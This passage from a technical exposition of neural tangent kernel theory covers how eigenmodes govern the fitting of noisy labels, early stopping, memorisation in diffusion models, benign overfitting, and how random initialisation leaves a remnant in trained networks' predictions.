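An eigenvalue of zero belongs to a pattern of predictions that no small parameter change can produce. If a photograph appears twice in the training set, once with label 1 and once with label 0, any model gives both copies the same prediction, so the pattern $(1,-1)$ has eigenvalue zero. Training moves both outputs to 0.5 and cannot bring the loss on the two copies below 0.25. A model with fewer parameters than examples always has such patterns. A straight line has two parameters, so when it is fitted to 100 points, at least 98 of the 100 eigenvalues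 are zero, and training converges to the least-squares line instead of the labels.

Training never removes the initial function's component along a zero mode. If the model is linear in its parameters, its outputs never have such a component. A linearised network's outputs can have one, because they include the initial function as an added constant. The network's final outputs then match the labels in the modes with positive eigenvalues and the initial function in the rest.

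Wide networks rarely have zero modes. For the two-layer ReLU networks that Arora and colleagues studied, all eigenvalues of the limiting kernel matrix are positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel. If all images have the same length as vectors, this condition rules out little more than exact duplicates.

A positive eigenvalue can be so small that its mode takes a very long time to fit. Suppose two nearly identical photographs have different labels, and the kernel value is 1 for each photograph with itself and 0.999 between the two. At a learning rate of 0.5, one step is enough to fit the average of the two labels. The error in the difference between them takes almost 1,400 steps to halve, because that mode has eigenvalue 0.001. After a realistic amount of training, the outputs can therefore still be far from the limit $u=y$.

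### How far a prediction rests on its own label

The solution is linear in $y$, so it also shows how much each label contributes to each prediction. Let

$$M_t=I-e^{-\eta Kt}.$$

Raising label $j$ by one unit raises the prediction on example $i$ at time $t$ by exactly $(M_t)_{ij}$, whatever the other labels are. This makes $M_t$ a label-influence matrix. Its diagonal entry $(M_t)_{ii}$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ rests on its own label. All entries are 0 before training. At the end, if no eigenvalue is zero, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are 0, so each prediction depends on its own label alone. In between, similar examples influence one another's predictions. The diagonal entries add up to

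$$\sum_{j}\left(1-e^{-\eta\kappa_jt}\right),$$

which rises from 0 to $n$ and can serve as a count of the labels memorised so far.

A training set contains ten photographs of the same kind of animal, nine correctly labelled $+1$ and one wrongly labelled $-1$. The kernel value is 1 between any two photographs and 1.1 between each photograph and itself. The kernel matrix therefore has eigenvalue 10.1 for the pattern in which all ten predictions change equally, and eigenvalue 0.1 for the nine patterns that distinguish the photographs. The initial outputs are zero and the learning rate is 0.01.

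| Step | Weight on the example's own label | Weight on each other label | Prediction on the mislabelled photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 588 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.88 | 0.01 | −0.76 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.001 | −0.99 |

At step 100, the model predicts the correct sign for the photograph with the wrong label because the nine other labels together outweigh its own. Once the fast mode has settled, the ten weights add up to 1 and the prediction equals $1-2d$, where $d$ is the diagonal entry. The prediction therefore becomes negative, matching the wrong label, when $d$ exceeds one half.

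The time until the model fits the wrong labels depends on how many there are. If a fraction $\rho$ of the group is mislabelled, the time is $\ln(2-2\rho)$ divided by the product of the learning rate and the small eigenvalue. When that product is 0.001, this gives 588 steps for 10% wrong labels and 336 for 30%. At 50%, the correct label no longer has a majority in the group, so the model cannot recover it. Systematic errors are learned faster. If someone labels every husky as a wolf, many similar photographs share the error, so it has a large eigenvalue and the model learns it as quickly as it would learn the correct label.

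### Noisy labels and the time to stop

Suppose that $y=y^*+\varepsilon$, where $y^*$ holds the clean labels and the entries of $\varepsilon$ are independent random errors with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the components of the initial outputs and of the clean labels along the $j$-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1. Along this mode, the gap between the outputs and the clean labels at time $t$ is

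$$e^{-\eta\kappa_jt}(a_j-b_j)+\left(1-e^{-\eta\kappa_jt}\right)\varepsilon_j .$$

Independent errors of equal variance have variance $\sigma^2$ along every eigenvector. Squaring the gap, averaging over the noise and adding up the modes gives the expected error against the clean labels:

$$\mathbb E\,\|u_t-y^*\|^2=\sum_j\left[e^{-2\eta\kappa_jt}(a_j-b_j)^2+\left(1-e^{-\eta\kappa_jt}\right)^2\sigma^2\right].$$

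In each mode with a positive eigenvalue, the part of the expected error from the initial function fades, and the part from label noise grows from zero to $\sigma^2$. If all eigenvalues are positive, a fully trained model has an expected error of $n\sigma^2$, which equals the expected total squared noise in its labels.

Early stopping means ending training before the model has fitted all its labels. A single mode has its lowest expected error at

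$$t_j=\frac{1}{\eta\kappa_j}\ln\left(1+\frac{(a_j-b_j)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The best time to stop training is later when the initial outputs are further from the clean labels and earlier when the noise is stronger. If the initial outputs already match the clean labels in some mode, as those of a pretrained model might, the best stopping time for that mode is zero, because training it only adds noise.

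If the labels contain any noise, stopping at some finite time beats training to the end. Late in training, only the slowest mode still changes, and the noise it fits outweighs what remains of its initial error. The gain from stopping early may be small, though, because all modes have to stop at the same time.

The example has two modes with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, a learning rate of 1 and an initial function of zero. The clean labels have components $(1,0)$, and we use one draw of the noise, with components $(0.3,0.3)$. The last column gives the average over all noise with $\sigma=0.3$.

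| Time | Squared error, fast mode | Squared error, slow mode | Total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.0002 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 1000 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

The near-perfect result at time 1.5 is luck. The output in the fast mode rises from 0 toward the noisy label 1.3 and happens to pass the clean value 1 on the way. With noise of $-0.3$ it would approach 0.7 and never get near 1. On average, the best time to stop is about 2.5, with an error of 0.083, less than half of the final 0.18. Stopping at time 5 is nearly as good, because the labels in the slow mode contain only noise and the network has fitted just 5% of it by then.

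If the clean components are $(0,1)$ instead, the useful pattern is in the slow mode. Stopping at time 5 leaves an expected error of 0.99. Stopping at the best time, about 250, gives an error of 0.173, compared with 0.18 if training runs to convergence. Early stopping thus helps substantially when the clean labels lie along modes with large eigenvalues, but hardly at all when they lie along the slowest modes. The formula measures only whether the model corrects wrong labels on the training inputs. The error on new inputs also depends on how the model extends its fit beyond the training set.

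### Early experiments with random and corrupted labels

Two studies from 2019 tested whether real labels lie along the fast modes, using small image collections. Arora and colleagues wanted to explain why large networks can fit randomly labelled images perfectly but take longer than with true labels, as had been observed in 2017. They used two classes each from MNIST and from CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, with 10,000 training images per collection and the labels $+1$ and $-1$. Their network had 10,000 hidden units, and they trained its first layer by gradient descent on all images at once.

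The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix fell off quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while the random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. As the solution predicts, the network fitted the true labels faster. Arora and colleagues also tested a worst case, using the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the labels, and training was slower still.

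The same decomposition gives the distance that the parameters travel. Starting from an initial function of zero, the squared distance between the first and the final parameters is

$$y^\top K^{-1}y=\sum_j\frac{(\text{label component along mode }j)^2}{\kappa_j}.$$

The weights must move farther to fit a label component in a slow mode than one of the same size in a fast mode. In the example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, fitting the clean labels takes a squared distance of 1, and fitting the noisy ones takes 10.7, of which 9 comes from the small error in the slow mode. Arora and colleagues proved that, for losses between 0 and 1, the average loss on new data is at most about $\sqrt{2\,y^\top K^{-1}y/n}$, where $y^\top K^{-1}y$ is this squared distance. The bound can be computed from the training data without training a network. When they replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones,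 the bound rose nearly in step with the measured test error.

The other study, *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019), proves for two-layer networks what the example of the ten photographs shows by hand calculation. It assumes that the inputs lie in tight clusters, that the members of a cluster share one true label, and that an adversary may change up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels in each cluster. If the numbers representing different classes are at least $\delta$ apart and $\rho$ is at most $\delta/8$, early stopping recovers the true class of every training input, including the mislabelled ones. For two classes with labels 0 and 1, that allows 12.5% wrong labels. The required width and number of steps depend on the clusters, not on the number of examples.

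The proof splits the residual into a part from the clean labels, which lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and a part from the label errors, which lies along eigenvectors with small ones. Li and colleagues also showed that the weights must move far to fit the errors. Fitting two inputs at distance $\varepsilon_0$ whose labels differ by $\delta$ requires the weights to move by at least about $\delta/\varepsilon_0$.

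Their simulation trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 400 points in two clusters. They gave 30% of the points a random label, so about 15% of all labels were wrong, slightly more than the theorem allows. After 80 steps, the points with wrong labels still had clearly higher losses than the rest. After 4,500 steps, the losses of the two groups overlapped because the network had fitted the wrong labels too.

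Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 MNIST digits, half of them with random labels. After 200 passes through the data, it reproduced the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did badly on new digits. When they stopped after a few passes, it gave almost all the training digits their true labels. The theorem doesn't cover this network or its optimiser, but a separate measurement supports the same explanation. For a network with 270,000 parameters and 10,000 photographs of airplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 singular values of the matrix of slopes exceeded a tenth of the largest. The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are the squares of these singular values, so all but 10 to 20 modes were at least a hundred times slower than the fastest. All the label errors in these experiments were random, which is the favourable case for early stopping.

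The distance argument also shows why more data delays the fitting of noise. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, considered any model with a fixed kernel that starts from zero and is trained on the averaged loss. To fit a fixed share of the noise on $n$ examples, the parameters must move a squared distance proportional to $n$. Gradient flow covers a squared distance at most proportional to the training time, so fitting that share takes time of at least order $n$.

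### Copying in diffusion models

The question matters in practice for diffusion models, because for them memorising means reproducing training images. A diffusion model that removes the noise from a finite training set as well as possible generates only copies of the images in that set. Large image generators reproduce some of their training images, but most of their output is new.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale portraits from CelebA. At regular intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted each as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

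Image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training images began to appear after roughly 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images. Between these two times the model generates good new images, and this window grows linearly with the number of training images, $n$. By these figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before its images reached their best quality. Networks with more units per layer reached both times sooner, by the same factor.

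Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time until copying grew in proportion to $n$ even when they used every image at every step, so the growth isn't only due to each image coming up less often in a larger collection.

They explain the two times with an exactly solvable model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays frozen at random values and whose trained parameters start at zero. With many more features than images and many more images than pixels per image, the eigenvalues split into a large and a small group, as Urfin and colleagues later found for tangent kernels. The generalisation time therefore does not depend on $n$, while the memorisation time grows like $n$. Once memorisation begins, the training loss keeps falling while the loss on new images rises. If the images outnumber the features, the model lacks the capacity to memorise them, however long it trains.

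In 2026, Urfin and colleagues traced the group of small eigenvalues to the repeated use of each image with different draws of noise. With a single draw per image, the problem is ordinary regression with noisy labels and that group is absent. With several draws, the error of a model stopped at the best time vanishes as the number of images grows, but the error of a model trained to the end does not.

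Urfin and colleagues also tested the role of the slow modes in a kernel model for CelebA by keeping only the modes with the largest eigenvalues. The number of modes needed for good images hardly changed with $n$, while the number at which the model began to copy training images grew in proportion to $n$. In a network of ordinary width trained on 256 images, about half of the outputs after 10,000 steps were copies without their penalty on the slow modes, and none were with it.

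The solvable model of Bonnaire and colleagues identifies memorising with a rising loss on new images, but a model can overfit in this sense without producing copies. In their own networks, copies appeared some time after the test loss had begun to rise. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, found a much wider gap. They analysed kernel models with about as many images as pixels and found three phases:

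- Up to a training time of order $d$, the number of pixels, the model learns how pixel values vary together across images, and its error on new images reaches its minimum.
- Over times that grow like higher powers of $d$, the training loss falls to nearly zero. The model fits each training image with a narrow bump in its output around that image and loses what it had learned about the variation of pixel values. It still does not produce copies, because the path along which it generates an image almost never comes close to a bump.
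- Copying starts only after times longer than any fixed power of $d$.

In the overfitting phase, as in every phase before copying starts, the model's outputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and are neither realistic data nor copies. The theory therefore explains why a model can reach a low training loss without copying, but the model it describes would never generate a convincing face. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues say that going beyond this requires features learned during training, a network architecture suited to images, or simpler data.

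The long delay may explain why copying is hard to observe in experiments at ordinary scale. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports difficulty finding any CIFAR-10 setting that gave both good images and eventual copying within a practical number of steps. The paper conjectures that in most practical settings, copying would take longer to appear than any reasonable training run.

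### When memorising does no harm

A model can fit wrong labels and still predict well on new inputs, unlike the models in the examples so far. If we train on the ten photographs from before, one of them mislabelled, until the model fits all ten labels exactly, it outputs $-1$ on the mislabelled photograph. With an initial function of zero, its prediction on an eleventh photograph of the same kind, with kernel value 1 to each of the others, is the sum of the ten labels divided by the largest eigenvalue, $8/10.1\approx0.79$, which is close to $+1$.

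This works because the kernel has two parts. The value 1 shared by all pairs spreads every label over the whole group, and the extra 0.1 that each photograph has with itself lets the model fit an individual label without affecting anything else. Theorists call this benign overfitting, meaning that the model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well on new inputs.

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues summarise how the extra part arises for wide networks on data with many dimensions. Independent inputs are then nearly perpendicular to one another, so the nonlinear part of the kernel almost vanishes between different inputs and remains only on the diagonal. This diagonal part acts like a built-in penalty, so on new inputs the fully trained model predicts as a penalised linear model would. This limits the functions it can learn. With about $d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the model learns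 only the linear part of the true function, and it needs about $d^2$ examples to learn the quadratic part.

Ordinary kernels lose this protection when the dimension stays fixed and the data grow, because the training inputs fill the space and the correction for one label also changes predictions at new inputs nearby. For several common kernels, including tangent kernels, researchers have proved that the error of the fully fitted model does not fall to zero with more data. For some of them, it remains proportional to the noise.

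Park and colleagues got around this obstacle by choosing the starting values differently. In their two-layer ReLU networks, a tiny share of the hidden units starts with ordinary random weights. Each of the others initially responds only to inputs in a small patch around a random point, and the patches shrink as $n$ grows. Training then has two parts, as in the photograph example. The ordinary units learn a smooth function, which in the limit matches the result of regression with a penalty, and the patch units add a narrow spike at each training input to close the remaining gap to its label. The spikes cover so little of the space that a new input almost never lands on one. As $n$ grows, the training error and the excess error on new inputs both go to zero, and the fully trained network fits every label exactly.

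The theorem has strict conditions:

- The inputs must be uniformly distributed on a sphere, and the labels must lie between $-1$ and $1$.
- The patches must have the right size for the number of examples before training starts.
- The sufficient width grows at least like $n^8$, or $10^{24}$ units for a thousand examples before constants.
- The training time grows like $n^3$, and the proof covers gradient flow only.

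In the proof, the network stays close to a fixed-kernel model throughout training, so the linear equation describes all of it. Park and colleagues also computed this model's solution on a three-dimensional problem, where the excess error fell from 14% of the noise variance with 250 examples to 0.55% with 4,000. They leave open whether a network with ordinary starting values can develop such narrow units during training.

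## What remains of the initial function on inputs the model was not trained on?

On the training inputs, the initial function decays to zero in every mode with a positive eigenvalue, but on other inputs part of it usually remains. The final prediction on a new input is the sum of a part that comes from the labels and a part left over from the initial function, and further training does not change the second part.

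### The prediction at any input

With a fixed kernel, the prediction on any input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x)=-\eta\,K(x,X)\,(u_t-y),$$

where $K(x,X)$ is the row of $n$ kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. The solution for the training outputs already gives the residual on the right as $e^{-\eta Kt}(u_0-y)$. The right side is therefore a known function of time, and only an integral remains. Since $\int_0^t\eta e^{-\eta Ks}\,ds=K^{-1}(I-e^{-\eta Kt})$, the prediction is

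$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)K^{-1}\left(I-e^{-\eta Kt}\right)(y-u_0).$$

For gradient descent with finite steps, $(I-\eta K)^k$ replaces the exponential. If some eigenvalues of $K$ are zero, we only need to invert $K$ on the other modes, because $K(x,X)$ has no component along the zero-eigenvalue modes.

Lee and colleagues sort the terms by origin. The labels contribute $K(x,X)K^{-1}(I-e^{-\eta Kt})\,y$, and the rest comes from the initial function. At the end of training the exponential is gone, and

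$$f_\infty(x)=K(x,X)K^{-1}y+\Big[f_0(x)-K(x,X)K^{-1}u_0\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the part of the initial function that remains however long the model is trained under this equation, and it does not depend on the labels. Weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero, can remove it.

### One training input and one test input

Suppose a model has two parameters. Its only training input has features $(1,0)$ and label 1, and a test input has features $(1,1)$. The initial parameters are $(0.5,\,0.8)$, so the model initially predicts 0.5 on the training input and 1.3 on the test input.

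The second feature of the training input is zero, so the loss does not depend on the second parameter and gradient descent never changes it. The first parameter rises from 0.5 to 1, so the test prediction ends at $1+0.8=1.8$. A model that starts with both parameters at zero ends at $(1,0)$ and predicts 1.0. Both models fit the label exactly, so the training data provide no basis for choosing between their predictions.

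In the formula, $K=1$, $K(x,X)=1$, $u_0=0.5$ and $f_0(x)=1.3$. The label part is 1 and the remnant is $1.3-0.5=0.8$, which is the starting value of the parameter that no training input uses.

| $\eta t$ | Training prediction | Test prediction | Test prediction from a zero start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
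| ∞ | 1 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

The initial function's contribution to a test prediction can also grow. With initial parameters $(0.5,-0.5)$, the test prediction starts at 0 because the two parameters cancel. Training replaces the first parameter with a value that depends only on the label but leaves the second at $-0.5$, so the final prediction is 0.5 instead of the 1 that zero initial parameters would give.

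A second training input with features $(0,1)$ would remove the remnant in both cases, since training would then determine both parameters.

### What the training data cannot predict

The term $K(x,X)K^{-1}u_0$ has the same form as the label part, with the initial outputs in place of the labels. It is the prediction at $x$ of a model that starts from zero and trains until it reproduces the initial function's values on the training inputs. The remnant is the error of that prediction, the part of $f_0(x)$ that cannot be predicted with the kernel from those values. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proved this decomposition in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* for networks in the kernel regime.

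At a training input, the inference is perfect and the remnant is zero. At an input whose kernel value with every training example is zero, the training examples provide no information about the initial output, and the prediction stays at $f_0(x)$ throughout training. Most inputs lie in between. In the earlier example of ten similar photographs, the remnant on an eleventh photograph of the same kind is $f_0(x)$ minus 0.99 times the average initial output on the ten. If the initial outputs average 0.4 on the ten and the new photograph starts at 0.7, the remnant is 0.30. Training has replaced the part of the initial output that the whole group shares, but the new photograph's difference from the group average remains.

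Networks tend to fit training data with slowly varying functions. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect that what remains of the initial function is mostly its fast oscillations, which a limited number of training inputs cannot determine.

### Why training ends at the nearest function that fits

A model with more parameters than examples can usually fit the labels in infinitely many ways. In the example, every parameter pair $(1,b)$ fits, and gradient descent converges to $(1,0.8)$, the pair closest to the initial parameters. For any model with fixed slopes and a kernel matrix without zero eigenvalues, gradient descent likewise converges to the fitting parameters closest to the initial ones.

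Each step moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients, $\nabla f(x_i;\theta_0)$, so the total movement is also such a sum. Any other parameters that fit the labels differ from the final ones by a vector that changes no training prediction and is therefore perpendicular to all these gradients. By Pythagoras, adding this vector to the total movement increases the distance from the start.

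Zhang and colleagues restate this in terms of functions. Here, the distance between two functions is the size of the smallest parameter change that turns one into the other. Training ends at the function nearest to $f_0$ among those that the model can reach from its start and that fit the labels. The squared distance between $f_0$ and that function is given by the earlier formula $y^\top K^{-1}y$ with $y-u_0$ in place of $y$, and it equals 0.25 in the example.

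For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single input number, Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, worked out what this distance measures. It is the curvature of the change. The trained function $g$ minimises

$$\int\frac{1}{\zeta(x)}\left(g''(x)-f_0''(x)\right)^2dx$$

among the functions that fit the labels, up to an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the width. The theorem first subtracts a suitable straight line from the labels, because straight lines have no curvature. The weight $1/\zeta$ depends on how the starting weights and biases are drawn. With uniform draws over a wide enough range it is constant, and the change $g-f_0$ is then a natural cubic spline, the smoothest curve through the given points. With standard Gaussian draws it grows like $(1+x^2)^2$, so a bend at $x=2$ costs 25 times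 as much as the same bend at $x=0$.

Suppose the network has only two training inputs. The smoothest curve through two points is a straight line, so training adds roughly a straight line to the initial function, and every bump in $f_0$ between the two inputs remains when the loss reaches zero. With more inputs, the spline can follow $f_0$ more closely and cancel more of it, but bumps narrower than the gaps between the inputs remain.

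### How much error a random start adds

The remnant adds error on average. Suppose the starting functions average to zero at every input over the random draws, and the kernel is the same for every draw. Write the final error at $x$ as the error of the zero-start model plus the remnant. Squaring gives two squares and a cross term, and averaging over the draws removes the cross term, because the remnant is linear in $f_0$ and averages to zero. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on the added error follows:

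$$\text{expected error}=\text{error from a zero start}+\text{average squared remnant}.$$

A single random start can still predict better than the zero start by chance. If the true value at the test input in the example is 1.8, the random start predicts it exactly and the zero start is off by 0.8.

The average squared remnant falls as the training set grows, since more of the initial function becomes predictable. How fast it falls is the subject of Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*. They start from an identity that holds at every stopping time. Subtracting $f_0$ from the predictions leaves a model that starts at zero and trains on the labels $y-u_0$. A model that starts at $f_0$ and learns a target $f^*$ therefore has exactly the same error as one that starts at zero and learns $f^*-f_0$. (The formula they print for the solution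 lacks the time in the exponent and has the residual's sign reversed, but the identity also follows from the correct one.)

The initial function of a very wide network is rough. Chen and colleagues measure roughness against the kernel's eigenfunctions, which play the role of the eigenvectors of $K$ for the whole space of inputs. A function is smooth in this sense if its components along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues are small. Roughly speaking, a function needs a smoothness of at least 1 for a model to reach it from zero with a finite parameter movement. A random initial function on $d$-dimensional inputs has smoothness $3/(d+1)$, which is at most 1 when $d \geq 2$. Even when the target $f^*$ is very smooth, the difference $f^*-f_0$ that the model has to learn is as rough as $f_0$.

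The error on new inputs then falls only as $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ with the number of examples $n$, even with the best stopping time. Chen and colleagues prove that a network can get arbitrarily close to this rate, and that it cannot do better when the labels are noisy and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. By comparison, the rate they use when the initial function is zero and the target has smoothness 1 is $n^{-(d+1)/(2d+1)}$.

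| Input dimension $d$ | Growth in data that halves the error, random start | The same for a zero start, target smoothness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 20 times | 3.8 times |
| 100 | 20 billion times | 4 times |

In simulations with 5 and 10 input dimensions, the error of networks with an ordinary random start did fall more slowly than that of networks with a zero start. On images, ordinary networks with random starts do well, although the theory predicts that the random start should ruin their predictions because the initial function is much less smooth than the labels. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, the smoothness of the initial function is about 0.004. Chen and colleagues estimated the smoothness of the labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images and found it far higher. They take the contradiction as evidence that the kernel theory does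 not explain the success of real networks.

The rate at which the remnant of the initial function decays describes only very large $n$ and does not determine how large the remnant is. If the initial function's outputs are ten times smaller and the kernel is the same, the squared remnant is a hundred times smaller at every $n$, and it may be too small to matter at practical values of $n$.

### Tests on a sine curve, house prices and digits

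Zhang and colleagues tested the decomposition by training a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units each on ten points from $\sin(4x)$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$. Its starting weights were ten times as large as a common default, which makes the initial function large and the effect easy to see. The trained network passed through all ten points but oscillated between them. They then computed the final function from the decomposition, using other wide networks that started from zero, and it closely matched the oscillating curve. Networks that started from zero and trained on the same ten points gave a much flatter curve.

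The second test used the Boston house price data, with 13 properties for each of 506 entries. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on 400 entries and tested it on the other 106. The decomposition again predicted the randomly started network's outputs on the test entries. A zero-start network gave clearly different outputs, with a much smaller test error. The random starting weights were again large, five times the default.

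For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the kernel regime, using four hidden layers of 400 units, a classification loss, small batches and the Adam optimiser. Starting from a zero initial function still sped up training and improved accuracy on new digits, and the network exceeded 90% accuracy on both training and test images after one pass through the data. The decomposition does not apply in this setting, so the experiment tests only the benefit of the zero start. Zhang and colleagues add that the advantage is largest early in training, because the initial function's influence shrinks as training continues.

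### The spread over random starts

Training the same wide network from different random starts gives different predictions at $x$. With a fixed kernel, all of this variation comes from the initial function. Lee and colleagues describe the variation exactly at infinite width.

The output of a wide random network is a sum of many small independent terms, so before training the predictions on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Let $C(x,x')$ be the covariance of the initial predictions on two inputs. The final prediction adds and subtracts these Gaussian variables with fixed weights, and is therefore Gaussian too. With $A=K(x,X)K^{-1}$, it has mean $Ay$ and variance

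$$C(x,x)-2A\,C(X,x)+A\,C(X,X)\,A^\top .$$

This is the variance of the remnant. Replacing $A$ with $K(x,X)K^{-1}(I-e^{-\eta Kt})$ gives the mean and variance at any earlier time.

Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples and followed their predictions along a line between two training inputs. The mean and spread of the predictions across networks agreed well with the formulas throughout training.

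Practitioners use such groups of networks, called deep ensembles, to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. The spread looks like the result of Bayesian inference, which conditions a probability distribution over functions (the prior) on the data to get the posterior. If the prior is Gaussian with covariance $C$ and the labels have no noise, the posterior at $x$ has mean $C(x,X)C^{-1}y$ and variance $C(x,x)-C(x,X)C^{-1}C(X,x)$. These formulas use only the kernel $C$, whereas the result of gradient descent depends on both $C$ and the tangent kernel $K$. The random initialization determines $C$, and $K$ determines how the training data correct the initial function.

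A calculation with one test input and one training input, whose label is 1, shows the difference. Let $C$ be 1 for each input with itself and 0.5 between the two, and let the corresponding values of $K$ be 2 and 0.75.

| Method | Mean at the test input | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior with prior covariance $C$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Bayesian posterior with prior covariance $K$ | 0.375 | 1.72 |
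| Gradient descent from random starts | 0.375 | 0.77 |

The ensemble has nearly the variance of the posterior with covariance $C$, but the mean of the other posterior. In general, its variance is never smaller than that of the posterior with covariance $C$, because that posterior uses the best linear prediction of $f_0(x)$ from the initial outputs and gradient descent uses a different one. Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent does not in general sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. In their experiment, the Bayesian prediction with covariance $C$ was similar to the ensemble's but visibly different.

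The ensemble does sample from the true posterior if only the last layer trains, because $K$ then converges to $C$ as the width grows. It also does so if $K$ is a multiple of $C$, as in networks without nonlinearities or biases, because the multiple cancels in $A$.

A change in training can also make an ensemble Bayesian. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022) describes a modification, proposed by He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh in 2020, that makes the ensemble follow the posterior with prior covariance $K$. Such a modification has to give the starting functions covariance $K$ instead of $C$, because the three terms of the variance formula then reduce to the posterior variance $K(x,x)-K(x,X)K^{-1}K(X,x)$.

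### Cancelling or choosing the initial function

If a single good prediction matters more than the spread, one remedy is to make the initial function zero. Setting all parameters to zero does not work, because the gradient of the loss is then also zero and training cannot begin. Very small random weights make the initial outputs small, but they also shrink the kernel, which slows training and may take it out of the kernel regime.

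Another shortcut is to set only the last layer's weights to zero. This makes the initial output zero, but it also makes the output's derivatives with respect to all earlier layers zero, because those derivatives are multiplied by the last layer's weights. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the kernel then contains only the last layer's contribution. A wide network initialized this way behaves as if only its last layer were trained.

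The doubling trick, which Chizat and Bach proposed in 2018, gives every unit of the last hidden layer a copy with the same incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weight, so the two cancel at initialization. Zhang and colleagues proved that this distorts the kernel of deep networks. The contributions of the last two layers of weights double, and those of all earlier layers vanish, because a change in an early layer affects both copies equally and cancels at the output. A network with one hidden layer has no earlier layers, so its kernel only doubles, which is the same as doubling the learning rate.

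Zhang and colleagues instead duplicate the whole network. Their antisymmetrical initialisation, which Chen and colleagues call mirrored initialisation, trains the difference of two copies with the same starting parameters:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,f(x;\theta)-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,f(x;\theta'),\qquad \theta'_0=\theta_0 .$$

The initial function is exactly zero. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so their sum equals the original kernel. In the two-parameter example, both copies start at $(0.5,\,0.8)$, and they end at $(1.21,\,0.8)$ and $(-0.21,\,0.8)$. The second parameters cancel in the difference, and the test prediction is 1.0. On the sine curve, the training loss fell much faster with this initialization than with the doubling trick. It also fell faster than in a network of the same doubled size with independent random copies, so the speedup did not come from the extra parameters.

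Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues subtract the initial function explicitly and add any function $m$ in its place:

$$\tilde f(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)+m(x).$$

The two added terms do not depend on the trained parameters, so the slopes and the kernel stay the same, but the model now starts at $m$. Training this network gives the same result as training the original one on the labels $y+u_0-m(X)$ and then adding the two terms to its predictions. At infinite width the result no longer depends on the random draw of the initial parameters.

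| Method | Initial function | Kernel | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random start | random | original | none |
| Last layer set to zero | zero | last layer's share only | none |
| Doubling trick | zero | last two layers doubled, the rest lost | a second copy of the last hidden layer |
| Antisymmetrical initialisation | zero | original | a second copy of the network, also trained |
| Shifted network | any chosen function | original | a stored copy of the starting parameters |
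| Average of $N$ networks | random, but averages out | original | $N$ training runs |

The shifted network requires storing the starting parameters, which doubles the memory for parameters, and evaluating the initial network on every input. The stored copy needs no gradients, so this takes less compute than training two copies. Averaging $N$ independently started networks divides the average squared remnant by $N$ and also gives their spread.

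On Kin8nm, a standard regression task about a robot arm, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues measured a test error of 0.099 for one shifted network whose output started at zero, 0.104 for an ensemble of five wide networks and 0.788 for a single ordinary wide network. The shifted network also had a penalty on the distance from its initial parameters, which the ordinary one lacked, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of the initial function.

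### When a non-zero start helps

By the identity of Chen and colleagues, learning $f^*$ from the initial function $m$ works as well as learning $f^*-m$ from zero. A non-zero start therefore helps when $f^*-m$ is easier to learn than $f^*$. Zhang and colleagues mention that this may hold for initial functions learned from related tasks, and recommend starting at zero otherwise.

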